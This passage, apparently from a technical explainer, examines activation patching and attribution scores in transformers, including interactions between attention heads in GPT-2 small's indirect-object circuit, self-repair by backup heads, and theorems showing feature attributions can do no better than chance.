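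The replacement also changed how the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand compared with other circuits. With optimal constants outside the circuit, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's. With the other replacements in this comparison, even smaller circuits had losses 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, arguing that a circuit based on careful study of the model probably contains the important parts. The argument is reasonable but not decisive. They acknowledge that optimal constants might activate a mechanism that the model did not previously rely on, which would make a small circuit look more complete than it is.

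### How swapping the names hides the induction heads

The IOI circuit includes four induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word and help detect the repeated name. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by their remove-one effects on 1,000 pairs of prompts. When the corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, all four induction heads were among the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit. Induction head 5.5 ranked second, with an effect of 1.08 on the logit difference. When the corrupted prompts instead swapped the two original names, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26.

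This is probably because a swapped prompt still repeats a name, so the induction heads detect a repetition in both runs and replacing their activations changes little. A prompt with three unrelated names has no repetition, so using its activations removes the signal that later heads depend on. Both rankings are correct. The first shows which heads matter to the difference between a repeated name and no repeated name, and the second shows which matter to the difference between two prompts that both repeat one. A researcher who ran only the second experiment and reported "the heads that perform IOI" would leave out a necessary step of the task.

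Other recent results were less sensitive to the replacement. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured interactions between the first four MLP layers of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should choose an ending above 32. The corrupted prompts changed the first year's ending to 01. All six interactions kept their sign whether the replacement was the mean activation over corrupted prompts or the activation from each prompt's corrupted version. The largest was 0.39 with the mean and 0.43 with individual prompts, although a smaller one fell by about a third, from 0.13 to 0.09. The two replacements may have given similar results because both came from the same corrupted prompts and so removed much the same information.

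Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. With one of their two search methods, setting a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than setting other tasks' circuits to zero. They repeated the experiments with mean values instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions. Changing the replacement value is less likely to alter a comparison between two circuits than an individual score, because the change affects both circuits.

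Trying many replacement values does not remove the need to patch components together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a component A that feeds a component B, with one number, a or b, for the output of each. Suppose that B recomputes to ma + c whenever a researcher patches A. When the researcher patches B instead, A keeps its clean value a₀. The term

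(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is then zero in both kinds of experiment, whatever the replacement values, so patching one component at a time cannot detect an interaction of this form. Connections in real models are not exactly linear, and Kadu and colleagues found no complete blindness of this kind among the interactions they tested in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. But in 171 of 185 runs, the mean square of this term was more than ten times larger when they patched both components together.

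### Arguments for a preferred replacement

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words because the corrupted prompt is then as ordinary as the clean one, and the model processes it normally. This is a strong reason to avoid noise and a fairly strong one to avoid zeros. It is less helpful for choosing between two ordinary prompts, because patching combines activations from both, and the combination may be abnormal even if both prompts are ordinary. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's activation can usually be predicted almost exactly from others in the same layer, so nearly any replacement produces a combination the model has never processed. An ordinary activation can also spoof, as in the classifier example.

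Heimersheim and Nanda emphasise controlling which information the replacement changes. Replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" reveals components that respond to the particular leader. It does not reveal components that only detect that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country. On IOI, changing "John and Mary … John" to "Mary and John … Mary" changes the correct name but keeps it in second place, so the experiment traces the name and not its position. Changing the sentence to "John and Mary … Mary" changes both the correct name and its position, so the experiment traces both. They suggest making small changes when exploring what each component tracks, and changing everything the circuit depends on when confirming that it is complete.

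To follow this advice, a researcher must decide what belongs to the task. Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros if the IOI circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and means if the researcher takes that behavior as given. Zeros also remove much else, so a head that matters only under zero replacement may not be involved in choosing a name.

These two arguments conflict on IOI. If the corrupted prompt should resemble the clean ones as closely as possible, swapping the names is better, because the result is another IOI prompt. If it should lack the information the task needs, three unrelated names are better, because a swapped prompt still has a repeated name. Unrelated names should therefore be better for finding the heads that detect the repetition, while a swap is more precise for finding the heads that carry the repeated name's identity.

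A third argument is that the replacement should disturb the model as little as possible. Small changes keep interactions small, so the scores nearly add up. In the product example, a baseline of (1.9, 2.9) gives single effects of 0.29 and 0.19 and an interaction of only 0.01. But the total effect is then only 0.49, and the scores leave the remaining 5.51 of the output unexplained. If the replacement equals the clean activation, the interaction is zero, but so is the total effect. A small disturbance is therefore useful only if it still removes the information in question.

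Optimal ablation meets this condition by choosing the least damaging constant among those that carry no information about the prompt. It gives up the other two aims, because the constant may be an activation that no prompt produces, and because the replacement also removes information unrelated to the task. It also complicates the definition of v, because the best constant for one head can depend on which other heads are missing. If a researcher finds new constants for every set, v(A) and v(B) use different replacements from v(none), and part of the measured interaction may come from that change. Using the same constants for every set avoids this problem, but they will not be optimal for all of them.

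## How large are interactions in real networks?

Researchers can measure how strongly a component interacts with the rest of a model by patching it in both directions and comparing its restore-one effect with its remove-one effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did this for every attention head on five tasks, using models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The two effects are nearly equal on some tasks, but on others a head with a very large effect in one direction has a small effect in the other.

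### Where the gap comes from

The gap arises because the residual stream carries information past any one component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "bypass" to mean everything that arrives by routes other than that component. For an attention head, the bypass includes the outputs of the other heads in its layer.

Let h be the component's clean output and r the clean bypass, and let h′ and r′ be their corrupted values. Let Ψ(z) be the logit difference that the later layers compute from a stream z. Then

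restore-one effect = Ψ(r′ + h) − Ψ(r′ + h′),

remove-one effect = Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′).

Both make the same change to the component, but the bypass is corrupted in the first line and clean in the second. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the interaction between the component and its bypass, which the paper calls INT:

INT = Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′) − Ψ(r′ + h) + Ψ(r′ + h′).

The remove-one effect is therefore the restore-one effect plus INT. This is the interaction formula for two heads, with the bypass in place of the second head.

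The paper takes its other terms from causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of the routes by which a cause produces its effect. It calls the remove-one effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the restore-one effect the pure indirect effect (PIE). Some authors use "natural indirect effect" for the restore-one effect, so readers can't tell from the term alone whether an experiment starts from the clean or the corrupted run. The word "pure" can also mislead. The restore-one effect passes only through the component, but its size depends on the corrupted bypass, just as the size of the remove-one effect depends on the clean bypass.

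INT is zero if the later layers respond to the stream in a straight line. Otherwise it depends on their curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the response changes. If δ_M = h − h′ and δ_B = r − r′, then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the mixtures between the clean and corrupted values. The reason is that each patching effect adds up the slope of Ψ along the same change δ_M. Moving the bypass by δ_B changes that slope by an amount that depends on the curvature. For example, suppose the stream is a single number and Ψ(z) = z²/2, which has a second derivative of 1 everywhere. If the corrupted values are 0 and the clean values are 3 for the component and 2 for the bypass, INT is 12.5 − 2 − 4.5 + 0 = 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1.

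INT is therefore at most the product of the length of δ_M, the length of δ_B, and the largest curvature between the clean and corrupted values. If a smaller prompt change moves both the component and the bypass half as far, the component's effect roughly halves while INT falls to about a quarter, so smaller prompt changes give more nearly additive scores. A large prompt change can still produce a small interaction if the later layers respond almost linearly.

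### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in each model once by each effect and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Changes one word between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
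| IOI | Swaps the two names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Changes a gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | Changes the ending of the first year to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Uses three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Uses three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | Changes the ending of the first year to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the most informative comparison, because they differ only in the corrupted prompt. They fit the curvature formula, since swapping two names changes the activations less than replacing all the names does.

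A correlation over all heads weights those that barely affect the output as much as the important ones, so the lowest correlations may partly reflect noise in the order of weak heads. But the rankings also differ for the strong heads. With unrelated names on IOI in GPT-2 small, only four heads are in the top ten of both rankings.

Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled with Tracr, which contain much less interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured INT in all 129 Tracr programs in one benchmark collection. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and input. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so two changes can interact only if some later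 operation uses both. A method that ignores interactions could therefore score well on these benchmarks and still fail on a trained language model.

### The heads of the IOI circuit

The most detailed results come from GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table shows nine of the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Previous Token Heads attend to the preceding word, and Negative Name Mover Heads lower the correct name's logit. Ranks are among all 144 heads in the model.

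| Head | Group | Restore-one effect (rank) | Remove-one effect (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
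| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 closely resembles the overlapping heads from the first section. The total effect on these prompts is 3.68. Restoring 9.9 alone gains 2.58, and restoring its bypass alone gains 3.39. These gains sum to 5.97, which exceeds the total effect because the interaction is −2.28, allowing for rounding. The head therefore accounts for 70% of the total effect if researchers restore it first and 8% if they restore it last. Splitting the interaction equally between the head and its bypass would give the head 1.43, or 39%.

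The measured effect of head 9.6 even changes sign depending on which run is patched. Patching its clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 1.09, but corrupting its output in a clean run also raises the logit difference, by 0.47. A researcher who relied on the second test, noising, would conclude that this Name Mover Head hurts performance on the task.

The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Heads 3.0 and 4.11 have almost no effect when restored alone, so nearly all of their remove-one effects are INT. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads rank in the top 26 by remove-one effect, but only head 5.5 does by restore-one effect. The remove-one effects of the S-Inhibition Heads are also mostly INT, and their restore-one effects are between −0.02 and 0.25.

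The choice of prompt probably explains much of this. The corrupted prompt contains neither of the clean prompt's names, so restoring a signal about which position to avoid cannot help later heads find the correct name. These heads interact with the words in the prompt as well as with other heads. As the previous section showed, the choice of corrupted prompt also determines whether induction heads appear important.

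Neither effect gives a complete list of the circuit's heads. Four backup heads that behave like Name Mover Heads rank between 4 and 12 by restore-one effect and between 15 and 128 by remove-one effect. Ranking by restore-one effect finds these four but misses most of the heads that detect the repetition.

The averages are precise, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than ±0.08, but the values vary a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the restore-one effect across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean. A head's average interaction therefore poorly predicts its interaction on any one prompt.

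### Removing several heads at once

INT describes one component against everything that bypasses it. Interactions between particular components require experiments that corrupt them together. Let loss(C) be the fall in the logit difference when researchers corrupt every component in a set C of an otherwise clean run. For two components, Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the cross-component interaction as

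xINT(A, B) = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B).

For larger sets, they use the same alternating sum as the Harsanyi dividend, applied to losses instead of gains. Their multi-component theorem then states that

loss(C) = the sum of the remove-one effects in C + the sum of xINT(T) over every set T of two or more components in C.

This is the rule that a set's dividends add up to its effect, measured from the clean run. Single-component scores can therefore predict the loss from removing a whole set only if the cross terms are small or cancel.

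INT and xINT have opposite sign conventions, which is easy to miss. For the three pairs from the first section, they are:

| Pair | INT of each head | xINT of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | −2 | +2 |
| Additive | 0 | 0 |
| AND | +3 | −3 |

Redundancy makes INT negative, because a clean partner reduces what a head can add, and makes xINT positive, because losing both heads does more damage than the two separate losses combined. In these examples the partner is the whole bypass, so the two numbers differ only in sign. In a real model, INT covers the entire bypass and xINT covers only the chosen components, so one cannot be calculated from the other.

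The effect of removing the whole IOI circuit shows how large the cross terms can be. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75. Corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Treating the circuit and the other 118 heads as two components gives

4.75 (circuit) + 1.44 (other heads) − 2.52 (xINT) = 3.67,

which matches 3.68 after rounding. If the circuit is intact, corrupting the other heads costs 1.44. If the circuit is already corrupted, corrupting them gains 1.08, because 1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08. The same heads therefore help the model in one case and push it towards the wrong name in the other. This is not just an effect of averaging: on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, removing every head did less damage than removing the circuit alone.

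The figure of 3.68 is also the total effect used above, because corrupting every head gives the final position exactly the state it has in the corrupted run. This is because only attention heads carry information between word positions, and both prompts in a pair end in the same word. By this measure, the circuit alone accounts for 129% of the total effect, so its loss cannot be a share of that total.

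The remove-one effects of the 26 heads sum to 5.66, fairly close to the joint loss of 4.75, but this does not show that the heads are nearly additive. Their individual INT values range from −2.28 to 1.24, and the cross terms between them have both signs, so large interactions can cancel in the sum.

Pairs of heads show where some of these terms come from. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition Head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token Head have negative xINT, down to −0.503 for heads 8.6 and 5.5. This fits a chain in which the S-Inhibition Heads use information from the earlier heads, so corrupting an S-Inhibition Head destroys less when an earlier head is already corrupted. All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition Head with a Negative Name Mover Head have positive xINT, up to 0.630. For example, corrupting head 8.6 halves the harm that head 10.7 does, from 1.25 to 0.62. Both the repetition-detecting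 heads and the Negative Name Mover Heads have positive INT, so INT alone could not distinguish these relationships.

### Backup heads that do not back up

Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backups because these heads had a noticeable direct effect after the three Name Mover Heads were knocked out. If a head is a backup in the ordinary sense, its remove-one effect should grow when the Name Mover Heads are gone. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this for all eight heads, and the last column shows how much each effect grew.

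| Backup head | INT | Remove-one effect, Name Movers clean | Remove-one effect, Name Movers corrupted | xINT with the Name Movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| 9.0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 |
| 9.7 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 |
| 11.9 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 10.6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
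| 10.2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
| 11.2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 |

Three of the four heads that behave most like Name Movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) show almost no interaction with the heads they supposedly back up. Their negative INT must come from other parts of the model. Head 11.2 responds most strongly, hurting the task in the intact model and helping once the Name Mover Heads are corrupted, even though its INT is almost zero.

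INT does not capture this response because its four runs use only head 11.2's outputs from the clean and corrupted runs. None of them uses the output that 11.2 produces when another head is removed from a clean run.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found strong redundancy in the group as a whole. Removing the three Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The two sets of results are compatible, because a few responsive heads can make the whole group redundant. Their sizes are not directly comparable, because Gong and colleagues set the removed heads to zero.

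They also tested how well different scores separated the eight backups from the other heads, using a measure that is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The best score from the intact model reached 0.665, while the growth in a head's effect after removing the Name Mover Heads reached 0.941. The growth after removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage reached only 0.40, so the backups' growth was specific to removing the Name Mover Heads.

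### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect* by replacing the outputs of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

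Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct word's logit without passing through later components. If a head directly adds 0.5 but replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and on some words the model did better without the head.

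Possibly 30% of the repair came from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before later components read it. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what is left even if no other component responds to the removal.

Self-repair can occur even if INT is zero. Suppose an early head writes 1, a later head always writes −0.6 times the early head's output, and all corrupted values are zero. The clean output is then 0.4. Corrupting the early head alone lowers the output by 0.4, and restoring it alone raises the output by 0.4, so its INT is zero. Its direct effect is 1, so the self-repair is 0.6. Corrupting the later head alone raises the output by 0.6, and corrupting both heads lowers it by 0.4, so xINT is 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.6. Although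 everything in this example is linear, xINT is positive because the later head recomputes its output when the early head changes. xINT can be negative for the same reason if the later head passes on the early head's signal instead of opposing it.

Like the later head in this example, Head 11.2 opposes the correct answer in the intact model, has almost no INT, and has a large positive xINT with the Name Mover Heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair generally works this way. On this account, some components, called counterweights, always oppose an earlier signal, and removing the signal also removes their opposition.

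Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea by asking four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of the effect. They moved these neurons gradually from their values on a true statement to their values on the matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much each later component contributed at each step. The contribution of a backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then rise, while that of a counterweight should follow a straight line throughout.

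Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. Lines fitted to three steps explained 65 to 91% of the variation in the intermediate steps, depending on the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence against treating every compensating head as a dormant spare, but it does not yet show that counterweights explain self-repair in general. The experiments in the four larger models cover only one task, and the components tested already had weights linking them to words about truth or falsity. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports that removing retrieval heads made certain backup heads contribute more, but removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to those backups did not, so a simple direct connection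 would not explain the increase. In the same paper, removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another almost eliminated the suppression from heads that suppress copying, while the net response of the backups grew. Both kinds of compensation may therefore operate together.

### Evidence beyond IOI

Redundancy and dependence also appear in other tasks and components. On the Greater-Than task, removing GPT-2 small's second MLP layer reduces performance by 0.374 and removing the third reduces it by 0.517, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing both reduces it by 1.107. Each layer partly compensates when the other is removed, so the two separate reductions add up to 0.216 less than the joint one.

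*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines groups of heads involved in continuing repeated text. Removing the five heads that behave most like induction heads had very little effect in GPT-2 medium (4.7%) and large (3.6%), but a large effect in four other models. In those four, the effect of removing the five heads plus the effect of removing the rest of their group was much larger than the effect of removing the whole group. The same kind of head can therefore look unimportant in one model because other heads compensate for its removal, and be credited with too large a share of the effect in another because the behaviour needs several heads at once.

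Interactions are also common in a very different kind of transformer. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, studied models trained on gene activity in individual cells. One analysis took the total effect, subtracted the sum of the single-component effects, and called the remainder R. The lower bound on non-additivity was then

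max(0, |R| − 1.96 × the standard error of R).

The bound was above zero in 10 of 16 pairs of runs from three tissues, and its median was 0.725 of the total effect. It can understate the interactions because those with opposite signs cancel in R, as they partly do in the IOI circuit. It may also overstate them because R includes any effect carried by components that nobody patched. Kendiukhov notes that the sample is small and that larger follow-up experiments are needed.

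### Where effects nearly add

The size of an interaction can depend as much on the distance between components as on their number. *Accordion* (2026) describes a language model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing three adjacent repetitions together did only 15 to 33% as much harm as the sum of the harms from removing each one separately. For three repetitions that were spaced apart, the figure was 96 to 103%. This suggests that effects are closer to additive when components are further apart, though the evidence comes from only four sets of each kind in one model.

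Individual neurons are often closer to additive than attention heads. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions among the most important neurons in two models, using 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The interactions varied from prompt to prompt and did not consistently correct the single-neuron effects, so the paper kept an additive ranking as a first approximation. That is reasonable for ranking neurons over many prompts, but an inconsistent interaction can still be large on a single prompt.

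Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capitals. Setting all 12 neurons to zero lowered the correct answer's lead over the other capital by 27%. The sum of the single-neuron effects explained 99% of the variation across subsets, and no pair had a detectable interaction. But replacing the same neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because those values barely changed between questions. The nearly additive effects therefore came from removing a roughly constant signal that the answers relied on, and the experiment found no sign that the neurons carried information about a particular country.

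Another experiment used questions with an intermediate step. For example, a model had to identify Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, from a riddle and then name his enemy, Scar. Yavuz patched in activations from a question whose answer was Simba, which often changed the model's answer from Scar to Simba. Across similar questions in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, a scaled sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84 to 90% of the variation in the effects of neuron subsets. The subsets had about a fifth less effect than the unscaled sum predicted.

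Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above the detection threshold, which was at least 5% of the group's full effect. Interactions below the threshold could still add up to a substantial total. A group of 12 neurons contains 66 pairs, so an average interaction of about 0.4% of the full effect per pair would be enough to explain the missing fifth.

The important neurons were also not unique, even though their effects on the logits were nearly additive. Patching the whole group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was possible because the answer changed when the summed effects crossed a threshold, and each subset's effects were enough to cross it.

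## When do attribution scores do no better than random guessing?

If effects are additive, there is no interaction to divide, so the scores are unique, but they can still fail to answer a user's question. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that many common scores for input features can do no better than random guessing at showing how a model responds to small changes in its input. An input feature might be a loan applicant's income or a pixel in an image. The theorems cover integrated gradients and SHAP, the usual name for Shapley values computed for input features.

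### A user's question as a hypothesis test

Two tasks motivate the work. In the first, called recourse, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would lower their predicted probability of default. In the second, a developer may want to know whether an image classifier relies on a spurious feature such as a watermark. Both want to know how the model's output would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

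Let f be the model, x the input and j the feature of interest. The user asks how f behaves as feature j varies between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ, where δ is the largest change the user cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues frame this as a choice between two hypotheses. For recourse, the null hypothesis might be that the output is higher on average just above xⱼ than just below it, and the alternative that it is not. For a spurious feature, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant over the range, and the alternative is that it changes by at least some amount ε.

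A test takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. It can use the scores in any way, including through a second machine learning model. Two numbers measure its quality:

- **Specificity:** the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true.
- **Sensitivity:** the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true.

Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the null hypothesis is true, that the test does not reject it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the alternative is true, that the test rejects the null hypothesis. A perfect test has 1 for both. A test that ignores the scores and rejects at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The two numbers sum to 1 for any such random test, whatever its rejection rate.

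### Which scores the theorem covers

The theorem applies to scores that are complete and linear. Completeness here means that the scores sum to f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline distribution. Linearity here concerns only additive models, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, and requires feature j to get the same score as it would if fⱼ were the whole model.

This condition is weaker than Shapley's additivity axiom, which covers the sum of any two value functions. Additivity and the null player axiom together imply it, because additivity lets a researcher score each single-feature function separately, and the null player axiom gives feature j nothing for the functions that do not involve it. The condition does not imply additivity. The rule that divides the total in proportion to restore-one effects violates additivity, but on an additive model it gives each feature exactly its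 own effect. The theorem therefore covers both that rule and every way of sharing Harsanyi dividends, provided that the replacement values for absent features do not depend on the features that remain.

On an additive model, the two conditions leave no choice of score. By linearity, feature j gets the score of fⱼ alone, and by completeness that score is

score(j) = fⱼ(xⱼ) − the average of fⱼ over the baseline distribution.

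SHAP, integrated gradients and every other complete and linear method therefore give the same scores on these models. The score depends on fⱼ only through its value at the input and its average over the baseline distribution.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. The first is that the class of models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight segments joined at bends. Networks built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, z) for an input z, satisfy this. The second is that the baseline distribution gives feature j some probability of lying outside the range the user asks about. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every test based on complete and linear scores satisfies

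specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No test can therefore guarantee better performance than a coin.

### Why one score fits opposite behaviours

The core of the proof needs only one feature. Suppose the input is 0, the baseline is the single value 1, and the user cares about changes of up to 0.25. The score is then f(0) − f(1). One model outputs −x everywhere. The other outputs x until the feature reaches 0.25, then falls in a straight line to −1 at the baseline:

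f(x) = x − (8/3) × max(0, x − 0.25).

Both models output 0 at the input and −1 at the baseline, so the feature gets a score of 0 − (−1) = 1 in both. But if the feature rises from 0 to 0.1, the first model's output falls to −0.1 and the second's rises to 0.1. Knowing the prediction as well as the score would not help the user tell the models apart, because both predict 0 at the input.

The table gives three more piecewise linear models. Each follows the formula in the first column up to 0.25, then a straight line to its output at the baseline.

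| Output up to x = 0.25 | Output at x = 0.1 | Output at the baseline | Score | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | Raises the output |
| −x | −0.1 | −1 | 1 | Lowers the output |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | None |
| x | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Raises the output |
| x | 0.1 | 1 | −1 | Raises the output |

The first three models have the same score but behave differently near the input. The first, fourth and fifth models behave identically near the input but have different scores. In the third row, a feature with no local effect gets a score of 1, and in the fourth, a feature with a clear local effect gets 0. A developer who took a score near zero to mean that the classifier ignores the watermark could be wrong.

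The same construction works for any additive model. We can choose how fⱼ behaves in a range around the input, then raise or lower it outside that range until its baseline average gives the desired score. The baseline distribution must extend beyond the range because otherwise these changes would not affect the average. To prove the inequality, we construct one model that satisfies the null hypothesis and one that satisfies the alternative, with the same score for feature j and the same functions for all the other features. The test receives identical scores for both models, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability h. Its specificity is then at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h, so their sum is at most 1.

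A test with a fixed threshold can do worse than random guessing. In the one-feature example, a positive score means that the output is lower at the baseline than at the input, so a user might conclude that increasing the feature lowers the output. This test is always wrong about the first model. It is also wrong about a model that outputs −x near the input and then rises to 1 at the baseline, because that model's score is −1. The test's specificity and sensitivity are therefore both zero.

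### A failure without interactions

This failure can occur even when the shares are unique. The models in the table have only one feature, and the counterexamples in the general proof of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* are sums of single-feature functions. In both cases, all joint Harsanyi dividends are zero, so every sharing rule gives the same scores, as with the additive pair of heads.

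The first two models in the table even have the same value function, with v(none) = −1 and v(all) = 0. No score calculated from v can distinguish them, whatever axioms it satisfies. Reporting interactions alongside the scores wouldn't help, because the interactions are all zero. Evaluating the model at one more input, such as 0.1, supplies the missing information. However, no additional evaluation could settle how to divide the −2 between the overlapping heads.

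*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports an experiment in which interactions do supply the missing information. Four models predicted the decisions of another model, Tev1-0.8B, on 55 inputs with a planted rule. Some rules required two trigger words to appear together (AND), while others required only one of several (OR). When given only single-word scores, the predicting models confused the two kinds of rule and almost always failed on inputs that contained only part of an AND rule. Adding the signs of pairwise interactions raised accuracy from 80.0% to 98.2% for one model and from 74.5% to 96.4% for another, but helped a third only slightly and the fourth not at all. The signs help because AND and OR rules have opposite interactions. They would not help with the models in the table above, which have no such interactions.

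### Average cases and trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, so a test could still be right about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove an average-case result for a simple class of polynomials, using a baseline distribution with a mean of zero. In this setting, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time.

A quadratic shows how such error rates can arise. Let f(x) = ax + bx², with an input of 1 and a baseline that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The output at the input is a + b and the average baseline output is b, so the score is a. But the slope at the input is a + 2b. If a = 1 and b = −1, the score is 1 and the slope is −1. If a and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the two signs differ 35% of the time. This falls to 25% if b varies half as much as a, and approaches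 50% as b varies much more than a. It approaches zero if b is almost always close to zero, because the model is then nearly linear. The average error rate therefore depends heavily on how curved the models are, and the polynomial result alone cannot establish the rate for trained networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues provide more direct evidence from experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks trained to high accuracy on each. They computed SHAP and integrated gradients for various features and compared the conclusions with how the networks actually behaved. In the recourse test, they checked whether the output increased or decreased with a feature. In the spurious-feature test, they checked whether the output varied with the feature at all.

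The datasets included a table of wine quality ratings and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When sensitivity is plotted against specificity, random guessing falls on the diagonal line where the two sum to 1. SHAP and integrated gradients were generally close to this line. The plain gradient at the input was sometimes better on the tabular data, but every method performed poorly on the images.

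Sensitivity and specificity are more informative here than accuracy. If 80% of features are locally flat, for example, always answering "flat" is right 80% of the time, but it has a sensitivity of zero and ignores the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues also compared the scores' accuracy with that of random guessing on the same unbalanced data, and the scores were no more accurate.

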